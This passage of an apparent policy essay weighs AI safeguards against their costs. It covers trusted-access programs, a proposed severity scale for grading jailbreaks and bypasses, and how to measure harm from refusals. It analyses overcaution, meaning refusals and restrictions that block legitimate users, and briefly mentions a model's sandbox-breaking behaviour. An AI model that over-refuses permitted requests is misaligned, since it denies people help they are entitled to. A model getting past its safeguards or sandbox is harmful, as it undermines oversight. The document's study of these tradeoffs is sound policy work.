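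People on free plans can't join the program, and independent researchers can't get beyond Defense Access. Companies can't use this access to build products that let customers prompt the model. In an October version of the program's rules, Anthropic wrote that it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether someone could compel an organization to hand over its access. Anthropic doesn't say how many applicants it turns away, so outsiders can't estimate how many legitimate users still have a reason to switch.

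Even a two-day wait for approval is too long for a team in the middle of a break-in. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack against it within hours, so a team in its position would need approval before an attack. If a small hospital hires a consultant, the consultant's firm needs its own membership and a separate approval to work for clients, which takes about another week.

There are similar schemes for biologists. By November 2026, organizations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a life sciences program as well as the cyber one, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has an identity-based scheme for security defenders, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. That program acknowledges that OpenAI's normal safeguards cause "high friction for some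 researchers". *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system modeled on banks' identity checks, in which AI companies would screen the model's outputs and monitor behavior over time. Institutions would vouch for users, so a biologist without an institution would have nobody to vouch for them.

Trusted access does not help the woman whose brother has taken too many pills, because worried relatives have no credentials to check. So any information that could protect him has to stay in the public version.

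### How serious is a bypass?

A company that learns of a bypass has to decide how much more to restrict. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for these decisions, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
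- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

In the detailed draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, reviewers add up the four scores and convert the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated level 0 and scoring stops.

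The draft illustrates this first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had gotten a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the bypass would have scored well above zero. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Capability gain measures what the model adds beyond the attacker's best alternative, so it covers the attacker's side of the net-harm formula. The Amazon bypass would probably be at level 0, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things. But the scale leaves out how the fix hinders everyone else, such as programmers whose harmless requests the new classifier flags.

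CNAS suggested its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic's proposal. Like Anthropic's scale, they cover how dangerous the unlocked abilities are and whether people could already get them elsewhere. CNAS also includes depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale and measures whether a bypass works only for a single reply or also for long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself.

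Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale but worry that developers grade bypasses of their own models, since admitting a serious one hurts their reputation. They want developers to publish their scoring rules and let independent experts hear appeals, with an outside organization eventually taking over the grading.

The scale has not become an industry standard. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1, a phrase that matches the scale's top level. But in November it still called the scale an early draft, and no other developer appears to have announced using the scale.

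### After acting

**Refusals should be logged by person as well as by request.** A log should show how many people a restriction affects, how often it blocks each of them, and whether they reword the request, accept a fallback or leave. It should also separate changes in the rules from changes in accuracy. Anthropic said that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop came from a decision to let the model look for software flaws, so it doesn't show how much better the classifier became at recognizing harmless requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. To check that the safeguards are as strong, an outsider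 would also need to know how many dangerous requests each version missed.

A company could ask refused users where they went, using a one-question survey under each refusal and another a few days later for users who agree to it. With 400 responses, a measured diversion share of 10% would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points if the people who responded were typical, which they probably wouldn't be. If people who switched were half as likely to respond as everyone else, a result of 10% would mean a true share of about 18%. The company should also survey users whose requests were answered, because some of them look elsewhere too.

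Blalock and colleagues used different starting dates to isolate the effect of baggage screening. A company can do the same by introducing a restriction to randomly chosen groups of accounts over several weeks. It should not randomly refuse people in an emergency, but it could give all of them the emergency number and vary the wording around it. Comparing how many people tap the number under each wording would help show whether enough of them follow the referral for a refusal to save lives.

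Incident databases could add a category for harm from denied help, with fields for what the person asked, what they used instead, what happened and how strong the causal link is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI, a new open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to an established center for coordinating software fixes. A similar tool could collect reports of harmful refusals. These reports would come mostly from people with a grievance and a way to publicize it, so they would be better for finding problems than for counting them, and vivid ones could distort policy as easily as vivid reports of bad answers.

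**A restriction should have a review date and conditions for ending it that are decided beforehand.** The company in the drug example could commit to lifting its restriction if the share of users who move to the unrestricted model exceeds the break-even figure. A restriction on attackers should end or shrink once equally capable tools are available to anyone, since by then it mainly hinders defenders. Reviews should be repeated because the alternatives keep changing, as they did when fentanyl followed heroin after the OxyContin reformulation.
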